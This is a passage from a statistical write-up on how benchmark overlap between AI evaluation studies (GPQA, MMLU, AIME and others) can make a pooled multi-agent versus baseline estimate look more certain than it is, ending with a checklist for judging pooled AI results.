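The sensitivity table includes only correlations within a study. Each of the 37 benchmark groups is one benchmark in one study, so GPQA counts as a new group each time a different study uses it. The overlap in benchmarks between studies is easy to count from the published table of contrasts.

| Benchmark, including its subsets | Studies in the pool | Contrasts |
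|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 3 | 34 |
| MMLU | 3 | 28 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 2 | 27 |
| GSM8K | 2 | 22 |
| CommonsenseQA | 2 | 22 |
| Total | 5 different studies | 133 |

These five benchmarks account for 28% of the contrasts. Two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, also appear in two studies each, which raises the total to 209 contrasts, or 44%. The studies may share fewer questions than these figures suggest, because some use only part of a benchmark. One tests just two of MMLU's subjects.

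Guides to meta-analysis usually cover correlated errors within a study. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024), for example, lists common control groups as a source. In an example from *Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part I* (2025), a guide to a statistics program, each study forms its own cluster because different studies report on different participants. AI evaluations lack this separation when laboratories reuse each other's test questions.

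Overlap of this kind would most likely make the published interval too narrow. Estimation error accounts for the smaller part of this problem. If two papers run the same baseline on the same items, their contrasts might have a correlation of 0.17, as in an earlier example. With a variance of 0.012, the covariance is 0.002, which is tiny compared with the heterogeneity. The covariance could be negative if one paper's system closely resembles the other's baseline.

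Real differences between benchmarks could matter more. If communication between agents harms performance more on GPQA than on most benchmarks, all three studies that use GPQA will show it, but together they provide only one piece of evidence about the average effect across benchmarks in general.

A rough calculation shows how much correlation would change the conclusion. Suppose the eight studies have equal weight and their averages have a correlation r. The true variance of the pooled mean is then proportional to 1 + 7r. The analyst estimates that variance from the scatter between studies, which is proportional to 1 − r because anything the studies share cancels out. The true standard error is therefore larger than the reported one by a factor of

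√( (1 + 7r) / (1 − r) ).

The interval extends 0.128 on each side of the estimate. A correlation of only 0.14 would widen it by a factor of 1.52, to 0.195 on each side, which is enough to reach zero.

Benchmark overlap alone probably produces a smaller r. If one contrast is drawn at random from each of two studies, the chance that both use the same benchmark is about 1% on average across all pairs of studies, or 2% with AIME and MATH included. Suppose true effects vary between benchmarks with a variance of 0.05, which is about enough to explain all the variation between the study averages. Then r would be about 0.05 even with AIME and MATH included, and the upper end of the interval would move from −0.067 to roughly −0.04, so the conclusion would hold despite this overlap. But the studies may also share language models, prompts, multi-agent methods or ways of choosing a baseline, which would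 increase r.

Putting studies that share a benchmark in the same cluster isn't practical here because too few clusters would remain. The five benchmarks in the table join five studies into one cluster, which leaves four clusters in total, or three if AIME and MATH are also counted. The smallest possible bootstrap p-value would be 2/16 (0.125) with four clusters and 2/8 (0.25) with three, so no effect could be statistically significant, whatever the data.

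A model with crossed random effects for the eight studies and about 26 distinct benchmarks would be more useful because it would estimate how much of the variation comes from benchmarks that several studies use. With so few studies, the estimate would still be imprecise.

### Questions to ask about any pooled AI result

1. What does the average describe, and who chose the studies? The multi-agent pool combines two kinds of baseline, and most of its studies are sceptical audits.
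2. How many independent groups are there? The count fell from 474 contrasts to 149 baseline groups and eight studies, and then to three or four clusters after merging studies that share a benchmark.
3. Do the assumed correlations stop at the edge of each study? If so, look for benchmarks, baselines and authors that several studies have in common.
4. Is heterogeneity larger than estimation error? With variances of 0.230 and 0.012, the correlation within baselines hardly mattered. With the variances the other way round, it would matter a great deal.
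5. Could the p-value have been any smaller? A bootstrap value of 2/256 was the minimum for eight studies, so it showed only that they all pointed the same way.
6. How much correlation between clusters would overturn the conclusion? Here it was about 0.14, well above the estimate for shared benchmarks alone but still a modest value.
7. What could the next system or study show? The prediction interval included clear gains for multi-agent systems, although the interval for the average did not.
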